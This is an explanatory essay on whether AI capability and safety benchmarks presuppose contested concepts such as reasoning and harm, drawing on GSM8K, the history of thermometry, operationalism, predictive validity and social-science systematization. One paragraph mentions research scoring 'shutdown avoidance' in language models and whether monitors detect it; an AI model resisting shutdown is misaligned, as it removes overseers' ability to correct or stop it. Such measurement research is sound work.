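# Whether AI capability and safety metrics presuppose contested concepts such as harm or understanding

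## What a metric has to assume before it can be built

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a metric, a rule that turns a system's behaviour on those tasks into a number. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and they usually report the number as a measure of something broader than the tasks, such as reasoning, understanding or harmlessness. Each of these is a construct, an attribute that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Turning a construct into concrete tasks and scoring rules is called operationalization.

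Competent speakers disagree about what words such as "understanding" and "harm" cover. Some hold that a system understands a subject if it reliably answers questions about it. Others think understanding also requires something more, such as a grasp of why the answers are right. People also disagree about what counts as harm, partly because their moral and political views differ. A score for "understanding" or "harmfulness" may therefore rest on a presupposition, a claim that readers have to accept for the score to mean what its makers take it to mean. Some readers may have good grounds for rejecting that claim. Philosophers of science, AI researchers and psychometricians (who design and study psychological tests) disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters.

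### GSM8K, from phenomenon to claim

A simple benchmark, GSM8K, shows where the presuppositions enter. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. In one problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, including herself. Half the people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. The problem is to find how many sodas are left. The answer is 14, but the paper's worked solution counts 3 extra sodas as drunk and gets 11. GSM8K no longer separates the best systems, but it is still a good example because few benchmarks look less controversial. By January 2025 the best systems answered about 95% of it correctly and some developers had stopped reporting it, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow,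 Vendrow and colleagues, 2025).

According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, benchmark makers name a phenomenon, choose a task to represent it, score the task with a metric, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

Cobbe and colleagues present the set as a probe of informal reasoning ability, and say that its difficulty lies in both interpreting the question correctly and reasoning through the steps. This assumes that both skills count as informal reasoning. If a model overlooked "including Tina" but reasoned perfectly from the wrong number of guests, its wrong answer would count as a failure of reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend assessing the weight of each skill separately.

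Contractors wrote the problems, some from drafts by the language model GPT-3. Other contractors then solved every problem from scratch, and the team fixed or dropped those on which the answers differed. The task assumes that a few thousand such stories represent the phenomenon, and that it is fair to require everyday knowledge such as the number of days in a week.

Cobbe and colleagues also had to decide whether to test arithmetic. Models in 2021 often miscalculated, so the researchers attached a calculator that filled in the results of sums the model had set up. This in effect excluded calculation from what they measured. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models on many tests, used the same problems but had the models do the arithmetic themselves, so a slip in multiplication counted against a model's "mathematical reasoning".

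The metric gives a response a point if its final number matches the answer key. This treats a correct number as a sign of correct reasoning, but when Cobbe and colleagues labelled sample solutions by their final answers, they noted that some reached the correct one by flawed reasoning. Scoring this way also assumes that the key is correct. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of problems were broken. *KisMATH* (2025) later checked 1,000 test problems and found a similar share, with 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers. Vendrow and colleagues put the share at 5% and regard their counts as lower bounds. One of their examples describes ten stalls of cows and, in the next sentence, "the twenty stalls". A model that points out the contradiction and declines to answer gets no credit.

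Choosing the test conditions also requires an assumption. One of the smaller models solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps before answering, and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. Reporting the higher figure assumes that written working is part of the ability rather than an outside aid.

OpenAI, which did the work, announced that its best system solved about 90% as many problems as real children. A small sample of 9-to-12-year-olds scored 60% on a test from the set, and the system scored 55%. OpenAI described the weakness the test exposes in AI as one of "commonsense multistep reasoning". The comparison with children assumes that similar scores indicate similar abilities in a child and in a system that drafts 100 solutions and submits the one a second model ranks highest. *TinyGSM* (2023), a paper on training small models for this test, goes further and treats "mathematical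 understanding" as something the problems require.

### Four kinds of presupposition

The assumptions in this chain are of four kinds, and they fail in different ways.

- Meaning: what the target word covers. Does "reasoning" include reading the question, or doing the sums?
- Success: which responses count as right, and under what conditions.
- Generalization: how far the result should extend beyond the items in the test.
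- Value: what is good or bad, better or worse.

Assumptions about generalization are the easiest to check, at least between similar tasks. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of word problems built to test whether models had overfitted to GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, probably because GSM8K problems had leaked into their training text. The leading models showed little or no drop, so their GSM8K performance does seem to generalize to similar word problems. Whether it generalizes to reasoning as a whole is a much broader assumption, which a second set of word problems cannot test.

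The kinds can also overlap. Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), took 100 GSM8K problems, changed the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each, and found that models did worse on the variants. They read this as a sign of limits in the models' logical reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original 25 models, using a regression that gives every problem its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of those cases.

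That last correction assumes a view of what reasoning is. Długosz and colleagues take mathematical reasoning to be "constructing logically consistent solution procedures, grounded in context and common sense", so they treat trouble with long numbers as something to correct for. Someone who counts accurate calculation as part of mathematical reasoning would leave it in. The count of 8 out of 20 does not depend on that choice, but the corrected result does if it is read as evidence about reasoning.

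GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, requires very few value judgements, since nobody disputes that a correct answer is better than an incorrect one. In a test of harmlessness, by contrast, a judge might read a model's reply to a question about picking locks and mark it safe or harmful. The judge needs a meaning for "harm" (does it include a small rise in the risk of burglary?) and a rule for success (does a curt refusal to a locked-out tenant count as safe?). A judge who marks the reply harmful normally also holds that the model should not have given it. Bean and colleagues remark that tests of bias use ideas of harm that vary between cultures and societies.

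### What a thermometer assumes

The same is true of measurement outside AI. Philosophers of science say that measurement is theory-laden, meaning that we can learn about the world from a reading only by relying on theoretical claims about the instrument and the thing it measures. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, an essay on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, Granados Mateo (2026) asks what had to be stabilised before "how hot" could become a number.

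Take a glass tube of mercury. Mark the level in melting ice as 0 and the level in boiling water as 100, and divide the space between into a hundred equal parts. If $V$ is the volume of the mercury, the reading is

$$T = 100 \cdot \frac{V - V_0}{V_{100} - V_0}$$

The formula assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Checking this directly would require already knowing the temperature, which the thermometer was meant to measure. The assumption also affects the readings. Suppose a liquid's volume is $V_0(1 + at + bt^2)$, where $t$ is the temperature on some other scale. A thermometer filled with it will read $t(a + bt)/(a + 100b)$. This agrees with the other scale at 0 and 100, but if $b$ is a thousandth of $a$, the thermometer reads 47.7 when the other scale reads 50.

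Real liquids do differ in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that no fact determines which of them expands most evenly until scientists choose one as the standard. Later writers considered this circularity less serious. Allan Franklin and colleagues pointed out that a mercury thermometer can be calibrated against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not presuppose the law of thermal expansion. In Chang's account, scientists corrected the concept of temperature and the instruments together over many rounds, each making the next more exact.

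A user can depend on these assumptions without knowing about them. If the theory behind a thermometer were false, a nurse's reading would lose its value even if she had never heard of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) makes this point with a similar example, then asks what harm theory-ladenness does if the theory is correct. Most philosophers of measurement now take some theory-ladenness for granted, because nobody could interpret a reading without assumptions about the quantity being measured.

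### Vague concepts and contested concepts

"Grade-school mathematics" is a vague concept. Some problems clearly belong to it and others clearly don't, but the boundary is blurred somewhere around early algebra. A test maker can draw the line at any reasonable place and few people will object. This vagueness does make the measurement somewhat less accurate. Specialists in physical measurement call the uncertainty that comes from a loosely defined target "definitional uncertainty", and a sharper definition reduces it.

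A concept is contested when competent users disagree about what it covers, and not only because they lack facts. For example, two researchers might know everything about how a model was trained and how it arrived at Tina's 14 sodas, yet one says that it reasoned while the other says that it matched the story to thousands of similar stories, and that this is not reasoning. More data will not end the argument if they already agree on the data. A stipulated definition will not end it either, because any definition precise enough to settle the case will favor one of their views.

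Many concepts are both vague and contested. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt use Otto Neurath's term "Ballung" for concepts whose scope is fuzzy and shifts with context, such as poverty. They argue that a single number loses part of such a concept's meaning, and that the concept needs several measures, chosen in light of the goals and values at stake. A precise income cut-off for poverty removes the vagueness, but people can still dispute whether income is the right thing to measure.

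### The weak claim and the strong claim

All metrics rely on assumptions, as thermometers do, and this alone is not a reason to reject them. The stronger, disputed claim is that AI metrics assume one side of an unresolved debate. If so, people on the other side could accept every recorded answer and still have a principled reason to reject what the score is said to show.

Whether a metric presupposes a contested concept may depend more on the claim made from it than on the test itself. With GSM8K, for example, saying that a model gave the keyed answer to 950 of 1,000 problems presupposes little beyond competent record-keeping, but saying that the model can reason presupposes much more, including a view on whether right answers count however the model reached them. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but want more clarity when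 its users extend the result to logical reasoning.

"Valid" here is a technical word. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct, and psychometricians look for that evidence in several places:

- Content validity is the degree to which the test items cover all the important aspects of the construct.
- Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with, or predict, an outcome that people already accept as a standard.
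- Convergent validity is the degree to which scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same or a closely related construct.
- Discriminant validity is the degree to which scores fail to correlate with tests of constructs that ought to be distinct.

There are five competing views of what a metric must assume about the construct it measures. The first is that a score records performance under stated conditions, is useful for what it predicts, and needs no contested concept. The second is that test makers must choose one explicit version of the concept, called a systematized concept, and write it down before they build anything. The third, from psychology, is that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of relations that a theory predicts among constructs and observable results. Realists such as the psychometrician Denny Borsboom argue instead that a test is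 valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The fifth view is that no definition can separate a thick concept from values, because thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "harmful", describe and evaluate at once. Some of its defenders draw on W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts.

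## The view that a score needs no contested concept

Two researchers disagree about whether a model that answers "14 sodas" has reasoned. An evaluator can try to avoid their dispute in two ways. An operationalist holds that "reasoning", as the evaluator uses the word, means only the test procedure, so the researchers have nothing left to disagree about. On the predictive view, the word's meaning does not matter as long as the score predicts an outcome people care about, such as how many invoices the model will process correctly next month.

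### The concept as the procedure

The physicist Percy Bridgman set out the operationalist version in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he came to it partly through his own laboratory work. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge failed there, which raised the question of what "pressure" meant when nobody could measure it. Special relativity had also shaken him. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, but Einstein pointed out that the phrase had no fixed meaning until someone specified a way of checking. Bridgman concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

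Some AI safety researchers hold a similar view. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids the word "intelligence", which has no agreed definition, and uses "capability" to mean what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. It treats "shutdown avoidance" as a label for a cluster of outputs under a scoring rule, and makes no claim about intent. Researchers can still check, for example, whether a given protocol elicits these outputs and whether a monitor can detect them.

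An advantage of this view is that two people who disagree about whether a language model can deceive anyone can still run the same prompts, apply the same rule and get the same count. Someone who thinks deception requires intent can accept the count while rejecting the label "deception". Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that what counts as AI capability depends on which measurement operations and scales we choose.

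The problem is that people interpret a score by its label. "Shutdown avoidance in 30% of runs" sounds like a claim that the system tries to stay on, regardless of the definition in the methods section. Bridgman also warned about this, writing that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff". A strict operationalist could name the result after its protocol instead, but readers would then need some other reason to care about it.

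### If every test defines its own concept

Bridgman accepted that length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing light signals are, strictly speaking, two concepts. By the same rule, every way of running GSM8K would measure a separate concept. A model that solves more problems when it writes out its working would have two unrelated abilities, and nobody could say that the lower score underestimates what it can do.

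The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would then multiply without end, whereas science aims at a simple and unified account. Donald Gillies objected that if the procedure defines the concept, the procedure is automatically valid, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is valid. For example, the worked solution to the soda problem wrongly gives 11. If "mathematical ability" just means agreement with that solution, a model that answers 11 has more of it than one that answers 14. An operationalist can reply that a second procedure, counting the sodas, gives 14. But this counts against the solution only if both procedures are supposed to measure the same thing. Realists about measurement argue more generally that it is hard to explain what scientists mean by error without a true value that exists independently of the procedure.

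Bridgman's partial answer was to let two procedures share a name if their results agree, within experimental error, wherever both apply. *Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a comparable check for AI. It uses Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how closely a benchmark's ranking of models agrees, on average, with the rankings from other benchmarks in the same domain. With no ties, $\tau$ is the number of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if two benchmarks agree on 40 of them, $\tau = (40-5)/45 \approx 0.78$. The paper counts an average above 0.7 as high consistency.

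But before running the check, someone has to sort the benchmarks into domains, and that means deciding which tests are supposed to measure similar things. Bridgman himself thought agreement justified keeping one name only on practical grounds, since two different quantities can happen to agree.

Hasok Chang, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on operationalism, reports these objections but defends a moderate version of the view, on which a measurement procedure fixes part of a concept's meaning and the concept's other uses supply the rest. We can then call a procedure valid if it fits those other uses. The psychologist Edward Tolman took this approach when he measured a rat's hunger by the time since its last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. Bridgman also softened his position, writing in 1938 that his equation of meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when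 taken out of context".

The moderate version is much more plausible, but it no longer lets evaluators avoid contested concepts, which was operationalism's appeal here. If a test of reasoning has to fit with the other things people mean by "reasoning", the evaluator again faces disagreement about those things.

### Scores as forecasts

The predictive view needs no theory of meaning, and machine learning adopted something close to it for practical reasons. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this adoption to the American defence research agency DARPA, which had funded years of overconfident promises about artificial intelligence. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. DARPA needed a way to tell whether the research it funded was making progress. In the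 late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, under which researchers worked on a narrowly defined problem with public data. DARPA then scored their programs on data the researchers had not seen, which it could do without first defining vision or intelligence.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) defends benchmarks as tools for ranking models. Accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but rankings often do, and an engineer choosing between two designs may need only the ranking. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts this, but adds that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. This seriously limits comparisons between companies' language models, which are usually trained on different data.

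Prediction can go a long way without any named construct. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) starts from an 84-by-133 table of public scores, with models on one side and benchmarks on the other. Most of the variation is roughly rank-2, which means that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark reproduce it fairly well:

$$s_{ij} \approx a_i b_j + c_i d_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, after any rescaling. The paper's program uses this kind of structure to fill in unmeasured scores. The program works just as well whether we call $a_i$ "reasoning", "general ability" or nothing.

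People who deploy AI systems care most about predicting performance in practice. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) says that a benchmark "is only useful if its metrics predict how judges perform in practice". The judges are language models that decide whether an AI agent operating a phone has completed its task. The paper tested 30 versions of such a judge to find which benchmark metric best predicted how closely a judge's ranking of agents would match a ranking based on human verdicts. The F1 score predicted this best, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It combines precision (the share of runs the judge passed that had really succeeded) with recall (the share of successful runs that it passed). Precision alone had no predictive power. I don't think a debate about the concept of a good judge would have revealed this, and the result illustrates why the predictive view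 appeals to engineers.

That standard is also demanding, and many benchmarks have not met it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines whether scores predict performance in deployment and concludes that benchmark success and deployment value "remain systematically disconnected". A score that once predicted performance can also stop doing so when developers start training models to do well on the test. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for a high score to indicate broader ability. The model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned "the intended concepts underlying the benchmark". Someone who holds the predictive view would have to drop the second condition or replace it with a record of successful forecasts.

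### What a forecast still assumes

The simplest forecast concerns more cases of the same kind. Suppose a model $f$ makes predictions for $n$ test cases, where $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Its benchmark error is the average penalty:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a test score is a good estimate of a model's average error on new cases: the model is independent of the test data, the test cases are independent draws from the same population as the new ones, and there are enough test cases. None of this requires a contested concept. But people usually want to conclude more from the score, and each further conclusion needs further assumptions.

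ImageNet is a set of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to measure progress. In its best-known contest, programs sorted images into 1,000 classes, and the lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Two later tests bear on whether programs got better at image classification in general. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set by the original method in 2019, models did about 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also held up on ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could.

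Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 120 are breeds of dog. About 20% of the images have several plausible labels but only one official label, and the contest gave credit if that label was among a program's five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program would therefore score a point for guessing "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan", but not for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer along with a mailbox and a street sign that were in the picture. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at image classification, but not claims about how often they will be wrong. They also find "image classification" vague unless it refers to a list of particular tasks. That vagueness limits what the scores can predict, but few people disagree on principle about how many dog breeds the list should include.

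WeatherBench compares weather forecasting models. Its targets, such as temperature and rainfall, are about as uncontroversial as a benchmark's targets can be, and Freiesleben and Zezulka rate its data and choice of tasks highly. In 2023 a machine learning model, GraphCast, beat a leading physics-based system on several WeatherBench metrics. This raises the question of whether an energy company should switch to GraphCast.

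That depends on which mistakes matter to the company. Suppose 40 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal odds, and the metric is squared error. A forecast of 20 mm for each town always scores $20^2 + 20^2 = 800$. A forecast that picks one town scores 0 half the time and $40^2 + 40^2 = 3{,}200$ the other half, an average of 1,600. The blurred forecast therefore has the lower average error, although it describes weather that will not happen. GraphCast tends to produce overly smooth forecasts at longer ranges.

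Errors in one direction can also be worse than errors in the other. Suppose one model overestimates solar power by 10 megawatts on half of all days, another underestimates it by 12 megawatts on half of all days, and both are otherwise exact. Their average errors are 5 and 6 megawatts, so the first looks better. If overestimates count three times as much per megawatt, because they can leave the grid short of power, the weighted averages are 15 and 6 and the ranking reverses. People who agree about the weather can still disagree about which model to use because they value the consequences differently.

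**The Fragile Families Challenge** of 2017 asked researchers to predict how 15-year-olds were doing, using survey data on 4,242 American families collected over 15 years. The six outcomes included school grades, perseverance or "grit", and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The score was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average in the training data. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. Of 160 submitted models, the best reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job.

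Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions of life outcomes are likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalized people. The stronger conclusion, that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, would follow only if the models came close to the best possible prediction and the survey missed nothing important. Interviews with 40 of the children and their families suggested that it did miss things. One girl did better at school than predicted thanks to a strong social network outside her immediate family, which the data did not cover.

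Freiesleben and Zezulka describe child wellbeing, a central concern of the survey, as a thick concept. Even the name "fragile families" implied a judgement about unmarried parents, and it was later replaced with "future families". A model can predict grades without anyone defining wellbeing, but claiming that it predicts wellbeing requires deciding how much grades have to do with it.

### Which cases are similar

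Every forecast extends a pattern from observed cases to new ones, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that observations alone do not determine how to extend it. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the first emerald examined after that date. A predicate is projectible if we are justified in extending it to new cases, as we are with "green".

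*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies this to AI evaluation. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with all the texts needed to answer them. We could describe this as success at legal reasoning, at answering questions from supplied texts, or at recognizing familiar patterns. All three descriptions fit every item in the test, but they imply different things about how the model would do if a lawyer asked for a memo that requires finding current case law. More test questions of the same type won't show which description to extend to that task.

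*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) uses the term "transferability assumption" for the common belief that performance on a benchmark entitles us to infer the broader capability. As an example of how this inference can fail badly, Reynolds cites legal research companies that advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation found that two of the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

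Defenders of the predictive view can reply that we should sample the cases we care about. Reynolds describes an imaginary Ontario law firm that does this. It tests an AI application on 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get, and a lawyer reviews every memo. The firm accepts defects in up to 3% of final memos. One of the termination memos has a defect, so the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, and the firm can use the application for those requests. But 18 of the notice memos have defects, and even the lower bound, 5.90%, is above the firm's limit.

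The firm gets a usable forecast without deciding whether the model can reason about law, but also without using the developer's benchmark score. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the inference from the benchmark. To find out whether benchmark scores predict defects, the firm would have to test several systems with different scores on the same requests. The local study also covers only the version tested, so a new model or database could require another study.

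Another reply is to let the data determine what is similar. The score-predicting program in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* partly does this, but it cannot reliably predict scores for a model whose profile has no close neighbour in the table. The paper suggests comparing such models by their training data, architecture and size. Someone would still have to choose those features, and people might most want forecasts for unusual new models.

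Goodman's problem therefore shows that a forecaster needs some way of classifying cases, but not that the classification has to be contested. Reynolds's firm accepts requests in English, under Ontario law, on one of two listed questions. Two lawyers who disagree completely about machine reasoning could still agree on which requests qualify. The predictive view survives the objection if its forecasts stay this specific, but a forecast about "legal work" or "reasoning tasks" needs a broader classification, where the disagreement can return.

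### Forecasting "safety incidents"

The outcome can bring a disputed concept back even when everyone agrees about the cases. Suppose a company wants a benchmark that predicts how many safety incidents a chatbot will cause in 100,000 conversations. Under a narrow rule, an incident is a conversation that leads to physical injury or a crime. A broader rule also includes demeaning replies and refusals to answer urgent medical questions. Imagine that the counts for two chatbots come out like this:

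| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 4 | 60 |
| Chatbot Y | 9 | 20 |

A benchmark that ranks X as safer predicts the ranking correctly under the narrow rule but reverses it under the broad one. Collecting more conversations would make the counts more precise but would not settle which rule the company should use. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues more generally that evaluators have to define the outcomes that matter in deployment as constructs, just as they have to define what a test measures.

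The company could instead predict something it can describe without the word "safety", such as hospital admissions or refunds. Reynolds's firm defines "defect" in a similar way. A memo is defective if the source of a citation cannot be found, a cited passage does not support the claim, or the memo omits an authority on a list that two lawyers prepared beforehand. Applying this definition still takes judgement, and the lawyers mark a case as disputed when they cannot agree. The 3% tolerance is also a value judgement, which the firm has to justify by the consequences of errors and the available alternatives.

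The company could instead predict people's verdicts, such as which replies a particular panel will mark as harmful. The phone-agent study has this kind of target, since it compares its judges with human verdicts. Such a forecast can be correct even if the panel is wrong about harm, because it is about the panel's verdicts.

With either approach, the company can make and check predictions without settling what harm is. To conclude from the results that the chatbot is safe, a customer must also accept that those outcomes, or that panel's verdicts, are a good guide to safety. The company could publish the counts under both rules and let customers decide which incidents matter to them, but it would then have no single safety ranking to advertise.

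## The view that the concept must be defined before the test

A company that wants a single safety ranking has to choose one rule for what counts as an incident. Some social scientists accept that researchers cannot avoid such choices and that metrics presuppose contested concepts. They recommend that researchers write down the definition they have chosen before building the test, so that other people can argue with it.

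The idea comes from political science, where researchers measure concepts such as democracy. Some call a country democratic if it holds competitive elections, while others also require civil liberties. A measure of democracy may be valid for one meaning and invalid for the other, so researchers must choose a meaning before they can judge the measure's validity. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, therefore urged political scientists to keep disputes about concepts apart from questions about measurement. They called the range of meanings people attach to a word the "background concept" and the version a researcher adopts the "systematized concept". They expected researchers with different goals to adopt different versions.

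*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought this tradition to computer science. It treated validity as a matter of degree that depends on context, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) then applied Adcock and Collier's distinction to generative AI. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller version with four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the individual measurements.

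### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring how much demeaning text about social groups a chatbot produces. The background concept includes everything anyone might mean by demeaning text, about any group.

The first step, systematization, narrows this to an explicit definition. The researchers choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and a general definition, such as text that has dehumanizing or offensive associations or threatens people's sense of security or dignity. That definition is still too broad, because readers will disagree about what is offensive. The researchers therefore look in fields such as sociolinguistics for patterns that an annotator could find in a text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or calling for its members to be treated like animals.

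Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs. The definition also needs a rule for combining the indicators, and here the researchers simply add them up. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times pattern $j$ occurs in output $i$, the amount of demeaning text in a set of outputs is

$$D = \sum_i \sum_j n_{ij}$$

The groups, the patterns and this formula make up the systematized concept. Nobody has yet decided who or what will do the counting.

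Researchers make that decision during operationalization, when they build the instrument. They might train a classifier or write guidelines for human annotators. The annotators could be sociolinguists, who are good at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups, who have relevant experience, or crowdworkers, who probably cost less but may need more training.

In the last step, application, the researchers collect outputs and use the instrument on them. Suppose a manager asks the chatbot for advice on hiring, and it replies that workers over 50 are "dead wood" and "a virus in any team". An annotator should count one comparison to an object and one to a disease, so the measurement for this output is 2.

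The 2025 version adds a process called interrogation, in which researchers check the definition, the instrument and the measurements, and revise them where necessary.

### Disputes about meaning and disputes about the instrument

A reader with a disability might object to that score of 2 because the list of patterns is too short: calling disabled people "inspirational" also demeans them. Her dispute is about the concept, so only a change to the definition would satisfy her, and she can argue for one without knowing how the classifier works.

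An auditor might instead find a bug that leaves comparisons to diseases out of the total, so the reply about older workers scores 1 when the published definition gives 2. This dispute is operational, because people who disagree completely about what is demeaning can still agree that the score is a mistake.

A written definition lets people check a test procedure against something outside it, which strict operationalism does not. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, for example, describes measurement error as the difference between the observed score and the systematized concept.

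The combining rule can also cause disputes about the concept. The reply about older workers scores 2, while a reply with a single recommendation to keep a group in cages scores 1. Anyone who thinks the second reply is worse disagrees with the definition, even if the annotators counted perfectly.

A bad result doesn't always show whether the definition or the measurement is at fault. Suppose researchers know that demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints, but their scores for it are unrelated to complaints. The list that defines which patterns are demeaning could be wrong, or the annotators could be miscounting the patterns. Wallach and colleagues suggest testing the same hypothesis with another instrument built on the same definition, such as a classifier trained to find the same patterns. If the classifier's counts rise with complaints, the annotators probably miscounted. If they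 don't, the definition is more likely to be the problem.

However, the separation is not perfect. If the chatbot called older workers "rock-solid", an annotator who followed the definition literally should count it, because one of the patterns in the example is describing a group as having the qualities of an object. Most annotators would probably leave it out because it is a compliment, but they would then be relying on their own idea of what demeans people. The researchers could tell annotators to ignore compliments, but that would also rule out "inspirational", which the reader with a disability wanted to add.

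### Benchmarks without a written definition

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their main examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both give a general definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to apply it, but the definitions leave open, for example, whether a true generalization about a group can be a stereotype. Crowdworkers who disagree about this will apply different concepts, and the benchmark will combine their judgements into one score.

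Even a concept that sounds technical can need many such decisions. AI developers want to know how much of its training data a model "regurgitates", partly because of copyright and privacy law. Someone has to decide whether a copied passage counts at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) or only at 50, whether a translation counts, and whether text counts if the model outputs it only under a deliberate attack. A company and a novelist suing it may well want these questions answered differently.

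Mathematical reasoning has the same problem. The MATH paper connects it with problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper connects it with what AI could contribute to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of mathematics benchmarks usually include some systematization, such as specifying whether the score depends on final answers or on the steps, but they find it incomplete.

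### How often benchmark makers define their target

The review by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how common the problem is. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for papers that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract left 2,189. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to reduce these to 522, and 29 experts then read those and kept 445. For each paper kept, one expert answered a list of questions. The review omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

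The experts judged that 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure. They classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested and the rest as widely agreed. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as people want, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its target.

These figures are less precise than they look. Two experts independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, which allowed Bean and colleagues to check how often reviewers agreed. They used a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

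$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of cases in which the reviewers gave the same answer and $k$ is the number of possible answers. It equals 1 if they always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as people who choose answers at random. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate.

The two reviewers agreed less on the questions that matter most here. They gave the same answer about whether a paper explicitly defined its target for 53.7% of papers. Chance alone would give 50%, so the kappa was only 0.073. They agreed 48.8% of the time on whether the definition was contested (kappa 0.317), and the kappa for the question about evidence of validity was 0.305.

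"Contested" was therefore a reviewer's judgement, and another expert might easily have judged differently. The category also included concepts that are merely vague, because it covered targets with no clear definition as well as those with many competing definitions. The review supports the claim that benchmark makers often measure things whose definitions are unsettled, but 47.8% is not the share of benchmarks that take sides in a real dispute.

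### Writing and checking definitions

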